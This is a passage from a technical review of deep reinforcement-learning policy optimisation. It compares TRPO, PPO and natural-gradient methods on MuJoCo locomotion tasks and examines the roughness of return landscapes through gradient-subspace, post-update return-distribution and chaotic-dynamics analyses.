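The 2015 experiments covered a swimmer, a hopper and a walker, but not HalfCheetah. TRPO learned all three gaits. The most relevant comparison for geometry was with the plain natural gradient, which uses the same Fisher matrix but multiplies F⁻¹g by a fixed step size. Schulman and colleagues tried step sizes that differed by factors of three and kept the best. The plain natural gradient did well on the swimmer and on balancing a pole, but it never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. This suggests that checking the size of every step helps. It is little evidence on whether the Fisher direction is better than the ordinary gradient, since they did not test an ordinary gradient with an equally careful step size.

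### PPO

PPO drops both the Fisher matrix and the constraint. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, work directly with the ratio r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) and maximise the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end, and ε is usually 0.2. For an action with an advantage of 2, the objective rises from 2 at r = 1 to 2.4 at r = 1.2, and then stays at 2.4, so there is nothing to gain from making the action more probable still. If the advantage is −2, the objective stops rising once r falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum ensures that mistakes still count: if a good action's ratio has dropped to 0.5, the objective is 1, and the gradient pushes the ratio back up. PPO makes several passes over each batch of data (10 is typical) with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size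 of each parameter separately.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with three seeds on each. It scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the clipping range ε, and penalties on KL divergence averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39.

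The negative average comes from HalfCheetah, so it is weaker evidence for a limit than it looks. If no other task fell below the random policy, HalfCheetah's score must have been −2.7 or worse. Such a score is possible because HalfCheetah episodes never end early and running backwards earns negative reward. A ruined Hopper policy falls over and collects a small positive return. The average therefore shows that HalfCheetah needed a limit under these settings, but not how much the other tasks needed one. The gap between clipping and the best KL penalty is small compared with the gap between either method and no limit.

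### Noisy gradients and a misleading surrogate

The geometric account assumes that the gradient and the surrogate are worth following within the trust region. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* measured both of these for PPO and TRPO on Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid (a three-dimensional human figure), but not on HalfCheetah.

Standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 steps of experience. The researchers compared these estimates with a reference gradient by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The main plots are for Humanoid and use a reference from ten million steps. The usual estimates matched this reference poorly, and the match worsened as training went on. The similarity was sometimes zero or negative. The plots for Hopper and Walker2d show similar trends with slightly better estimates, but their reference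 came from only about a million steps.

An estimate with low similarity can still be useful. In a space of 5,000 parameters, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in size, so even 0.1 would be far better than chance, and a small enough step in any direction with positive similarity raises the return. Low similarity does, however, explain why long steps are risky. TRPO's original hopper and walker experiments used a million simulation steps per update, nearly 500 times as many as a batch of about 2,000. The number of separate episodes also matters, and it decreases as agents improve. Two thousand simulation steps might contain 20 episodes if the hopper falls after 100 steps, but only two if it stays up.

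The value network supplies the baseline for the advantages. In the main plots, which are for Walker2d, it fitted its training targets well, including on data it had not seen, but its predictions were off by about 50 per cent from the true values. The targets are partly made from the network's own earlier predictions, so it can match them closely and still predict the return poorly.

A further test on Walker2d and Hopper compared different baselines. A much better value function, fitted to five million steps, made the gradient estimates considerably more consistent. The ordinary value network helped only a little compared with having no baseline, but this small improvement was important, because agents trained without a baseline scored almost ten times worse.

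The surrogate objective was the most direct problem for trust regions. The researchers plotted both the surrogate and the true return along the update direction and a random direction. The main plots are again for Humanoid, and the appendix has versions for Walker2d and Hopper. Early in training, the surrogate and the return had similar shapes. Later, with the usual amount of data, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. Using far more data largely fixed this for TRPO, but PPO's update still tended to point towards lower return.

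These results suggest a less geometric reason for limiting updates. If the update direction is unreliable, a short step does less damage, and the next batch of data gives the algorithm a chance to correct the error. This would be true of almost any sensible measure of step length.

### The additions in the code

Many of the same researchers then asked whether PPO's clipping was responsible for its advantage over TRPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the TRPO baselines lacked:

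- clipping the change in the value network's predictions
- dividing rewards by a running standard deviation of the discounted return
- setting the initial weights with an orthogonal scheme, scaled layer by layer
- shrinking Adam's learning rate during training
- clipping rewards
- normalising observations
- clipping observations
- using hyperbolic tangent units in the networks
- limiting the overall size of the gradient

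They tested every combination of the first four on Humanoid and Walker2d, searching separately for the best learning rate in each case. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the shrinking learning rate each made a significant difference.

They then tested the effects of the additions and the algorithms separately. PPO-M is PPO without the additions, and TRPO+ is TRPO with versions of them, plus a KL limit that can change during training. PPO-NoClip keeps a tuned selection of the additions but removes the clipping. Each score in the table is an average over at least 80 agents.

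| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

PPO beats TRPO by 470 points on Hopper. The lead shrinks to 47, which is within the margin of error, when TRPO gets the additions too (TRPO+), and it is 99 when neither algorithm has them. On Walker2d, PPO beats TRPO by 501 points and TRPO+ by 242, so the additions account for about half of its lead. When neither algorithm has them, TRPO is slightly ahead. On Humanoid, TRPO+ scores highest. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions matter more than the choice between the two algorithms. The table supports this, although PPO may have a real advantage on Walker2d.

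They also describe clipping as unnecessary for high performance. That is fair for Humanoid and nearly so for Hopper, but on Walker2d PPO-NoClip scored 425 points less than PPO. Without clipping, the best policy learning rate was 0.0000725 on Walker2d and 0.00006 on Hopper, compared with starting rates of 0.0004 and 0.0003 for PPO. PPO's rate shrinks during training, so these figures overstate the difference, but shorter steps evidently worked better in the search once clipping was removed. This may explain why removing the limit did so much harm in the 2017 experiment, which kept the other settings fixed.

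### Does clipping keep the policy in a trust region?

A weakness of clipping is that it doesn't affect the first step of each update, when every ratio is exactly 1. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the surrogate. If the step raises a good action's ratio to 1.5, the clipped objective is flat there, so that action contributes no gradient to bring the ratio back.

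On Humanoid, Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratio in PPO's updates repeatedly exceeded 1.2, with or without the additions. TRPO also exceeded this bound. The average KL remained modest for all three, but it rose during training for PPO-M (PPO without the additions), while for full PPO it peaked about halfway through and then declined. The additions therefore changed the trust region, even though the clipping rule was the same.

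*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) found the same weakness on Hopper. PPO with the usual ten passes over each batch consistently broke the ratio bound. PPO with one pass stayed within it, and so did the ordinary policy gradient, which has no trust-region mechanism. The paper attributes policy improvement to better value estimates and argues that enforcing a trust region has no strong connection with it. This fits the earlier finding about baselines on Hopper and Walker2d.

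However, a policy can break the ratio bound on its most extreme actions while changing little on average. Suppose an update moves one mean torque by 0.2 standard deviations, which gives a KL of 0.02. *KLip-PPO* (2026) treats this KL as equivalent to clipping at 0.2, and the first Hopper update in the 2017 PPO paper also had a KL of about 0.02. After this update, about 16 per cent of the old policy's actions have a ratio above 1.2, and the largest ratio among 2,048 actions would be nearly 2. Since TRPO limits the average KL, the average is the fairer test of whether PPO achieves the same thing, and PPO did reasonably well on it.

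### What is left of the geometric explanation

The case for limiting the size of updates is still strong. The natural gradient with a fixed step size failed on the hopper and walker, PPO without a limit collapsed on HalfCheetah, and PPO-NoClip worked with a low learning rate. But these results all concern step size. A carefully tuned learning rate, a KL constraint and a clipped ratio can each limit it, and on Hopper at least, the choice between them seems to matter less than reward scaling or weight initialisation.

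Some of the additions may be geometric in a loose sense. Normalising observations rescales the axes of parameter space, as it did for random search, and scaling rewards changes the steepness of the value network's loss. The experiments by Engstrom and colleagues show that clipping contributed less to performance than had been thought, but scale and curvature may still matter.

Testing the more specific claim, that KL is the right measure of distance, requires changing the metric and keeping everything else the same. The 2015 and 2020 comparisons did not do this, and both left out HalfCheetah, the task on which the lack of a limit did the most visible harm. Sullivan and colleagues examined a separate question, whether PPO's short steps protect it from cliffs, by comparing PPO with A2C.

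### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Huo, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients*, came closer to such a test. They kept A2C as the base algorithm and compared five ways of updating the policy. Two used ordinary gradients, one with plain steps and one with Adam. Two used established approximations to the natural gradient: conjugate gradient, as in TRPO, and K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix layer by layer. The fifth used their own approximation, SMAC, which takes much less computation. The table gives average final returns over five seeds.

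| Update | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1,672 | 181 | 213 |
| Adam | −646 | 304 | 79 |
| Conjugate gradient | 1,766 | 173 | 230 |
| K-FAC | 513 | 305 | 84 |
| SMAC | 2,936 | 331 | 204 |

On HalfCheetah, every natural-gradient version beat both ordinary ones by a wide margin, although the runs varied a lot (SMAC's standard deviation was 946). The other two tasks show no such pattern, and their scores are too low to be informative. The best Hopper agent got a third of the score for standing still. None of the Hopper agents learned to hop properly, so their ranking doesn't show which geometry suits a competent one.

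SMAC's win is also weaker evidence for the Fisher metric than it seems. The method replaces F with λI + uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, λ is a constant and u is the average of ∇ log π over a batch of 1,000 actions. Apart from a uniform rescaling, this changes the ordinary gradient only along u, one direction among thousands. The expected value of ∇ log π is zero over actions sampled from the policy, so u is mostly sampling noise. SMAC may still be useful, but it uses very little of the policy's geometry. The result for conjugate gradient is more relevant because that method uses a much fuller Fisher matrix. It too improved greatly on the plain gradient on HalfCheetah.

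Other researchers have replaced only the optimiser. SOAP is an alternative to Adam that uses approximate second-order curvature. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) tried it in PPO on Hopper and the four-legged Ant, with five seeds, and found no consistent gain. A new optimiser's ranking can also depend on tuning. *ANO* (2025) tested a new optimiser in SAC with ten seeds per task. It ranked first on four of five MuJoCo tasks with default settings, but on only two after tuning.

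*Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its method, EQUIP, changes the policy's gradient in SAC but not the loss, the value learning or the stored experience. It takes a few recent gradient directions, measures how the loss curves within the space they span, and rescales the gradient to balance upward and downward curvature. It then mixes the result with the original gradient, and uses the mixture if the measured curvature predicts a bigger improvement. On six MuJoCo tasks, EQUIP learned faster on average than SAC and two competing second-order methods. This is good evidence that curvature can help, but the curvature is that of SAC's loss, which is defined by a learned value function. EQUIP's rescaling doesn't use the KL between policies, so the result does not support TRPO's choice of metric.

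Muon, a recent optimiser for neural networks, uses another measure of distance. It treats the weights of each layer as a matrix and limits the spectral norm of the change, which is the greatest factor by which the change can stretch any input. According to *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), an update of size η then changes a layer's output by at most η times the length of its input. The paper's experiments used coding agents, but the same limit applied to a linear hopper policy would directly bound the change in the mean torques. It would not depend on the standard deviation, so it would permit the same shift of 0.1 whether the KL was 0.005 or 0.5.

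The best measure of distance may depend on the problem. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) compares Muon in theory with a simpler update that fixes the overall length of the gradient step. Muon has the advantage when the analysis measures gradients by the sum of their singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches its main directions), and the simpler update has the advantage when it measures them by the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. In the noise-free case, the guaranteed gain from each update also depends on how sharply the return curves under that update's measure of distance. Which update suits Hopper or HalfCheetah therefore depends on the curvature of their return landscapes.

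## What does the return landscape around a trained policy look like?

The shape of the return landscape around a trained policy depends on the distance and direction examined. In wide plots along random directions, the policy often sits near the top of a single broad hill. Along the policy gradient, the return sometimes rises a little and then drops by half. For some policies, one training update in ten removes most of the return, while other policies with the same return almost never lose that much after an update.

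### Drawing a slice

A slice is a plot of the return over a small flat piece of parameter space. The experimenter picks two directions u and v, which are vectors the same length as the trained policy's parameter vector θ, and measures the return of the policies θ + αu + βv over a grid of α and β values. The trained policy lies at α = β = 0. Parameter space has thousands of dimensions and a slice leaves out nearly all of it, so what the plot shows depends heavily on the choice of u and v.

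The simplest choice is to draw both directions at random, but their length needs care. Many policy networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying everything that feeds into such a unit by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, leaves every torque unchanged. A random change of 0.1 per weight then has a very different effect, so the same behaviour would seem to have a different landscape. Filter normalisation, which Li and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, avoids this by rescaling the random direction separately for each unit:

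d ← (d / ‖d‖) × ‖w‖

Here w is the vector of weights into the unit, d is the matching part of the random direction, and ‖·‖ is the norm. At 1.0 on the axis, the change to each unit's weights has the same norm as the weights themselves.

Return around a trained policy can be plotted along random directions, the policy gradient, or the updates a training algorithm makes. Sullivan and colleagues used the first two, and Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used the third in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*.

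| Plots | Directions | What 1.0 on an axis means | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues, surfaces | Random, filter-normalised | A change as long as each unit's weights | −1 to 1 |
| Sullivan and colleagues, lines | Policy gradient | A change of total length 1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Rahn and colleagues | Two actual updates | One update | −3 to 3 |

The surfaces for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah use a wide grid with 31 points per axis, and neighbouring points differ by about 7 per cent of the length of the weights. Rahn and colleagues trained two of their algorithms with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0003, which moves each weight by roughly 0.0003 per update. If a typical weight is 0.05 in size, each update changes it by 0.6 per cent, and it would take about 11 updates in a straight line to get from one grid point to the next. This conversion is rough because the networks in the two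 studies differ, but a drop in return only one update wide would usually fall between the grid points.

The two studies also average returns differently. Sullivan and colleagues averaged over many episodes with different starting states. If a small change to a policy makes the robot fall when it starts from 10 per cent of those states, and it loses 90 per cent of its return in those episodes, the average drops by only 9 per cent. The plot then shows a small dip where a plot from a single starting state might show a cliff.

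### Round peaks in wide plots

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* gives the best-known example of round peaks. It plots slices of the landscape around policies for a simulated 3D humanoid, trained using PPO with a network of more than 2 million parameters. The slices show a single, nearly circular peak that hardly changed as episodes grew from 1 to 10 seconds. When the researchers optimised a fixed sequence of actions instead of a policy, the landscape was noisy and had many peaks. The paper reports only learning curves for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so it shows round peaks only for the humanoid.

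The landscape is less regular for the benchmark bodies. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* plotted slices of the landscape around PPO policies for a slowly walking HalfCheetah and a balancing Hopper. The HalfCheetah slice had more false peaks when the policy chose torques directly than when it chose target poses that a second network converted into torques. Sullivan and colleagues' wide plots, which use the standard rewards, show a large semicircular ridge for Hopper. They also varied the network from 2 to 16 layers on Walker2d, and as it became deeper, the peak narrowed or the highest return fell, often both.

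Their noise figures also suggest that, on Hopper and Walker2d, much of the area around the peak consists of policies that fall over almost at once. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation of the returns averaged 109 per cent of the mean and the standard error 7.8 per cent, which fits 200 full episodes per point, or 200,000 steps. On Hopper, the figures were 27 and 0.8 per cent, which implies more than 1,000 episodes in the same number of steps. On Walker2d, they were 100 and 2.1 per cent, which implies more than 2,000. An average episode in these plots therefore lasted about 190 steps (1.5 seconds) on Hopper and about 90 steps (0.7 seconds) on Walker2d.

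Even a perfectly round peak in a random slice would be weak evidence of a round landscape. Suppose that a policy has 5,000 parameters, and that the return curves 100 times as sharply along 50 of them as along the rest. A random direction mixes all 5,000, so its curvature is close to the average:

(50 × 100 + 4,950 × 1) / 5,000 ≈ 2

The curvature along any other random direction is also about 2, so the contours look almost circular, even though the sharpest curvature is 100 times the flattest. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* shows that for a bowl of this kind, a slice can understate this ratio but never exaggerate it. Slices can also miss separate peaks, because a plane through one peak usually passes far from the others.

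A slice is more likely to hide a landscape's difficulties than to exaggerate them, so a difficulty that appears in a slice is stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the contours of a bowl look elongated in a slice, the bowl is elongated. If a slice is not convex, the full landscape is not convex either, though two apparent peaks may be two cuts through one curved ridge. These inferences assume exact returns, but the returns for the walking HalfCheetah and the balancing Hopper are averages of 10 noisy episodes.

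### Cliffs along the policy gradient

Sullivan and colleagues looked for cliffs in all 27 of their tasks. At checkpoints spread over PPO's training, they estimated the policy gradient, scaled it to length 1, and measured the return at 20 points along it, up to a distance of 0.4. They added 10 points near the start to catch early drops. They counted a checkpoint as having a cliff if the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 and the fall covered at least a quarter of the range of returns in the whole plot.

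A distance of 0.04 is short. In a network with 5,000 parameters, one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.0003 moves the parameters by about 0.02, and PPO takes many such steps per update.

Cliffs, or sharp drops in return, occurred occasionally in almost every task. In the Hopper plot, the return drops steeply along the gradient but changes much more gradually along a random direction. The most extreme cliffs were in easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

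Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scale could create apparent cliffs, since any peak looks like a cliff on a long enough axis. But they point out that on a double pendulum, the return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction at the same scale. To test whether the cliffs affect training, they chose 12 cliff checkpoints and 12 others, measured each agent's return over 1,000 episodes, trained it for 2,048 steps with either A2C or PPO, and measured it again. They repeated this 10 times per checkpoint. The table gives the average change in return for the setting with longer batches.

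| Learning rate | A2C, cliffs | A2C, others | PPO, cliffs | PPO, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −0.5% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.4% |
| 0.0001 | −7.0% | +4.4% | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| 0.01 | −3.9% | +2.9% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| 0.5 | −3.6% | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.3% |

A2C lost return at the cliff checkpoints in all four of these settings and in all four with shorter batches. At the other checkpoints, it gained return in seven of the eight settings. The published results have no error margins, but the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that most of the cliffs are real. Most updates probably did not fall off a cliff, though. If a fall halves the return, an average loss of 7 per cent means that about one update in seven fell, or one in five if the other updates gained 4.4 per cent.

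Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids the cliffs, but the table fits better with PPO having barely changed the policies. An algorithm that avoided cliffs and otherwise learned normally should have improved on the 12 ordinary checkpoints, as A2C did. PPO's average changed by less than half a per cent on both sets of checkpoints in every setting. The last row is especially odd because a learning rate of 0.5, more than a thousand times a typical one, should wreck almost any policy. Clipping could not prevent this because it does not restrain the first step of an update. Perhaps the new learning rate was never passed to PPO's optimiser. A2C's changes in that row are also puzzlingly modest for such a high learning rate.

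A fair test would compare the two algorithms at equal step sizes, for example at the same KL divergence. Sullivan and colleagues call their comparison preliminary and leave open which part of PPO is responsible.

### A few steep directions

*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) offers an explanation, based on curvature, for why the gradient leads to cliffs more often than a random direction does. The paper covers PPO and SAC on 12 tasks, with 10 seeds each. For PPO on Walker2d, the Hessian of the policy's loss had a few large eigenvalues (the curvatures along its main directions), and nearly all the others were close to zero.

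The researchers then took the 100 directions with the largest eigenvalues and measured how much of the gradient g lies among them:

fraction = ‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖²

where Pg is the part of g within the 100 directions. PPO's policy networks had about 5,000 parameters, so a random direction would score 0.02 on average. SAC's had about 70,000, so it would score 0.0014. The real gradients scored far higher, in most cases higher for SAC than for PPO, and the result held up when the researchers estimated the Hessian from only 2,048 steps. The steep directions also changed slowly. Those from step 100,000 still overlapped considerably with those from step 500,000. With randomly chosen training settings, however, the fraction varied widely for PPO's policies.

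The two-parameter ridge from earlier has the same property. At x = 1, y = 0.1, the gradient was (−100, −1,000), so 99 per cent of its squared length lay along y, the sharply curved direction. The slope along each parameter is the curvature in that direction times the distance from the best setting, so sharply curved directions tend to dominate the gradient.

This also explains why the two kinds of plot differ. A random step of length 1 moves the policy only about 0.14 (the square root of 0.02) within the 100 steep directions. If half of the gradient's squared length lay in those directions, a gradient step of the same length would move the policy 0.71 within them, five times as far, and the effect of curvature would be 25 times as large.

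The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Hessian in these experiments is of the loss, and *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* assumes that the loss and the return are strongly linked. That link can weaken late in training on Walker2d and Hopper, as the earlier plots of the surrogate objective showed. A Hessian also can't account for a sudden drop in return some distance from the policy, as the two-parameter hopper showed.

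The states that a body passes through also have low-dimensional structure. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, proved that, over short times, the states a policy reaches during training cluster around a surface with at most 2m + 1 dimensions, where m is the number of action dimensions. Roughly, each torque adds one dimension for its immediate effect and one for how that effect changes as the body moves, and the motion that would happen anyway adds one more. The limit is 7 for Hopper, whose observations have 11 dimensions, and 13 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, whose observations have 17. Their earlier paper, *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023), derived a limit of m + 1 for a differently defined set of states.

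The 2025 proof assumes smooth, deterministic physics and approximates an extremely wide network with one hidden layer by a model that is linear in the weights. On HalfCheetah, DDPG agents using this approximation earned practically the same return as agents using the real network once the hidden layer had more than about 33,000 units. On four MuJoCo tasks, the estimated dimension of the visited states stayed below 2m + 1, which agrees with the theorem. This is a weak test, because a steady gait repeats, so its states lie close to a closed loop, which has one dimension. The assumption of smooth physics is also doubtful whenever a foot strikes the ground.

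Some parameter changes should therefore have almost no effect on the return. Suppose the observations of a linear Hopper policy with 33 weights stayed within a 7-dimensional linear subspace of the 11-dimensional observation space. For each of the three torques, four independent combinations of weights would then never affect the output, so the return landscape would be exactly flat along 12 of its 33 dimensions. Observations from real gaits lie on curved surfaces, so the flatness would be approximate at best, and no one has shown how much of the flatness in these landscapes arises this way.

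### Returns after a single update

Rahn and colleagues studied the updates that training produces instead of choosing directions. Each update depends on a random batch of data, so the same policy can have many possible next versions. The post-update return distribution is the spread of returns across those versions. To exclude other sources of variation, they started every episode from the same state and turned off the noise in the actions.

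Their main results use the Brax versions of Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, so the numbers need not carry over to the MuJoCo tasks.

They examined 600 policies, from 10 checkpoints in each of 20 runs of TD3, SAC and PPO. For each policy, they made 1,000 separate updates, always from the same starting parameters, and ran each result for up to 1,000 steps. Besides the mean and standard deviation, they computed the left-tail probability:

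LTP = P(0 ≤ return < ½ × mode)

The mode is the most common return, estimated from the fullest of 100 histogram bins. If most of 1,000 updates to a Hopper policy give returns near 3,000 and 50 give returns below 1,500, the left-tail probability is 5 per cent.

Policies with similar mean returns had very different distributions of post-update return. For some policies almost no update did serious harm, while for others up to roughly 10 per cent of updates cut the return by more than half. All three algorithms produced policies with these heavy lower tails, which is further reason to doubt that PPO reliably avoids dangerous regions. The tails also make learning curves hard to read, because a sudden dip may come from one unlucky update to a policy that is otherwise learning well.

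Two SAC policies for Hopper earned similar returns, but one hopped with a bent body, sometimes faster, and the other hopped upright. The landscape around the bent hopper was full of sudden drops, and its return distribution had a thick left tail. The landscape around the upright hopper was smoother. When Rahn and colleagues zoomed in on the plots twice, the finer plots resembled the original, so the roughness appeared at more than one step size.

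The Control Suite's humanoid and four-legged tasks gave similar results. PPO's returns on four Atari games also varied a lot after single updates, but their distributions had different shapes, which the left-tail probability did not describe well.

Rahn and colleagues also trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies. Averaged over the tasks, the copies were about as fragile as the originals, so TD3's update method is probably not the only reason for the left tails. On HalfCheetah, the left-tail probabilities of originals and copies correlated at 0.98, which may mean that fragility there depends on the gait. On Walker2d, the correlation was only 0.22, although the copies and originals had similar mean returns.

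### How good policies fail

A return can be low because the whole gait is slower, or because a good gait ends in an accident. To find out which, Rahn and colleagues picked, for each task, 10 TD3 policies with a left-tail probability above zero. From the updated versions of each policy, they took one success, with a return within 10 per cent of the mean, and one failure, with a return below half the mode. They compared the two policies' rewards step by step.

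In nearly every pair, both versions collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one suddenly stopped. On Walker2d, the robot fell and the episode ended. On HalfCheetah, which has no early termination, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little or negative reward, though it sometimes recovered and resumed running at its previous speed.

The HalfCheetah result shows that early termination is not the only source of large drops in return. These comparisons do not establish why a gait is so sensitive.

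### Paths between policies

To look beyond the immediate surroundings of a policy, Rahn and colleagues drew straight lines between pairs of policies:

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α running from 0 to 1.

They first chose pairs of TD3 policies with similar average returns but different stability. When both policies came from the same training run, the return stayed high along the line between them, even when at least 100,000 training steps separated them. The landscape around the line changed gradually from rough to smooth. When the policies came from different runs, the line crossed wide valleys of very low return.

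For each task, a larger test used 500 random pairs of policies from the same run and 500 from different runs, with 100 policies along the line between each pair. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 to each parameter of every policy, and counted a collapse whenever the return fell below 10 per cent of the lower endpoint's return. Collapses were far rarer within runs than between them, and the same pattern held in four Atari games.

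Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours and stays within one basin of good policies. The results within runs support this well. The valleys of low return between runs are harder to interpret, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Reversing the order of the hidden units in a trained hopper's network, along with their connections, does not change how the hopper moves. But it does change the parameter list, and a network halfway between the two lists may not hop at all. Two runs could therefore find the same gait and still have a valley between them. Checking this would require matching up the two networks' units before interpolating between them.

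### Rejecting risky updates

If smoother regions lie within easy reach, an algorithm might find them by refusing some of its own updates. Rahn and colleagues tried this with a rule on top of TD3:

1. Sample the post-update returns of the current policy.
2. Let TD3 propose an update, and sample the post-update returns of the proposed policy.
3. Average the worst 10 per cent of the returns in each sample.
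4. Accept the update if the proposed policy's average is no more than a small tolerance below the current policy's. Otherwise restore the networks and the stored data.

The average in step 3 is called the conditional value at risk. The rule uses it instead of the left-tail probability because a uniformly bad policy can score perfectly on that probability. For example, a hopper that always earns 200 never drops below half of its usual return. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* handles a similar problem by measuring only policies that solve their task, but the share of policies this excludes differs greatly between methods. On the last five tasks, it excludes 27 per cent of PPO's checkpoints and 3 per cent of a genetic algorithm's.

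Rahn and colleagues applied the rule for 40 gradient steps to at least 10 starting policies per task, with five runs from each. The rule reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did from the same starting points. This comparison is needed because unusually fragile policies would probably become more stable after a few updates anyway.

The rule requires too much simulation for routine training. Judging one proposed update with 1,000 samples per policy, the number used for each of the 600 distributions, could take a million simulation steps, as many as a whole TD3 run in these experiments. The rule is useful as evidence that more stable policies lie only a few dozen updates away and that TD3's own updates can reach them. *Moments Matter* (2026) also uses return distributions to stabilise training.

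## What makes the return landscape rough?

A plot of the return can look jagged even when the landscape is smooth, because too few episodes were averaged. Foot contact, the divergence of nearby trajectories and early termination make the return itself change abruptly, and all three can act together on Hopper and Walker2d. There is good evidence that nearby trajectories diverge under trained walking and running policies. The best-developed theory of how this divergence roughens the landscape is limited, because its main theorem puts an upper bound on changes in the return but does not prove that they reach that bound.

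### Four causes

| Cause | What it does to a plot of the return | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Adds random jitter that differs each time | More episodes, or a fixed start and no action noise |
| Foot contact | Adds kinks or very steep sections where a foot only just touches or misses | Softer contact |
| Divergence of nearby trajectories | Adds ripples at finer and finer scales | Shorter episodes or heavier discounting |
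| Early termination | Adds sudden jumps | Switching off the termination rule |

Sampling jitter is the easiest source of roughness to rule out. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* demonstrated this jitter, but it disappears with a fixed start and a deterministic policy. Any roughness that remains comes from the task or the policy.

The other three causes are harder to separate because they reinforce each other. If a foot lands slightly early, the next stride starts from a different pose, and the difference may grow over several strides. Eventually the torso may tilt past the limit and trigger the termination rule, so that a small difference in posture loses most of the return.

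### How fast nearby trajectories separate

Suppose that a deterministic policy controls two copies of a body that start in almost the same pose. After t steps, the gap between them is roughly

gap(t) ≈ gap(0) × e^(λt)

where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. If λ is negative, the trajectories converge. If it is positive, they separate exponentially until the gap is as large as the body's normal range of movement. Motion that stays within bounds but separates in this way is chaotic, even though nothing about it is random.

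With λ = 0.05 per step, the gap doubles about every 14 steps, or 0.11 seconds on Hopper. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ, here 20 steps, as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. This is a rule of thumb, since the gap grows only 2.7-fold in that time. An initial error of one millionth would take about 276 steps to reach 1.

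Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents on the DeepMind Control Suite. They trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which trains its policy on predictions from a learned model of the task. From 20 starting states, they tracked initial gaps of 0.0001 between trajectories for 1,000 steps. The exponents were positive for all three algorithms on the cheetah and on the walker's standing, walking and running tasks. Dreamer V3's exponents averaged between 0.13 and 0.17 on the walker tasks and 0.034 on the cheetah, so gaps doubled about every 4 or 5 steps on the walker and every 21 on the cheetah.

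The Control Suite's episodes never end early, so termination cannot explain the divergence. Foot contact is not essential either, because Dreamer also had small positive exponents when it balanced a pole on a cart. With no torques applied, the exponent was zero in every task, so the divergence depends on how the policy drives the body.

The exponent can also fall without much change in the return. Young and Pugeault penalised Dreamer during training for actions that made its predicted trajectories spread out. On the standing walker, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065, while the return only fell from 973 to 962. On the cheetah, the exponent fell from 0.034 to 0.028 and the return from 738 to 675.

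Young and Pugeault perturbed the body's state, not the policy's parameters, and they did not test Hopper. But a small parameter change slightly alters the first torque and therefore the next state, and that difference then grows in the same way. The altered policy also adds a new difference at every later step.

### From diverging trajectories to a rough return

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, worked out what this divergence can do to the return. Their main theorem covers a deterministic policy in an episode that never ends, with discount factor γ. If λ is greater than −ln γ, a small parameter change of size δ changes the discounted return by at most

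K × δ^α, where α = (−ln γ)/λ

and K is a constant. The power α is called the Hölder exponent. With α = 1, the limit is proportional to δ, as it would be for a function with a bounded slope. With α below 1, the limit shrinks more slowly than δ, so it allows arbitrarily steep slopes at very small scales.

The formula comes from comparing how fast the trajectories diverge with how fast rewards are discounted. The gap between the two trajectories grows like δe^(λt) and reaches about 1 after T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on, the trajectories may have nothing in common, so all of the remaining reward can differ. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of that reward to γ^T, which equals δ^α.

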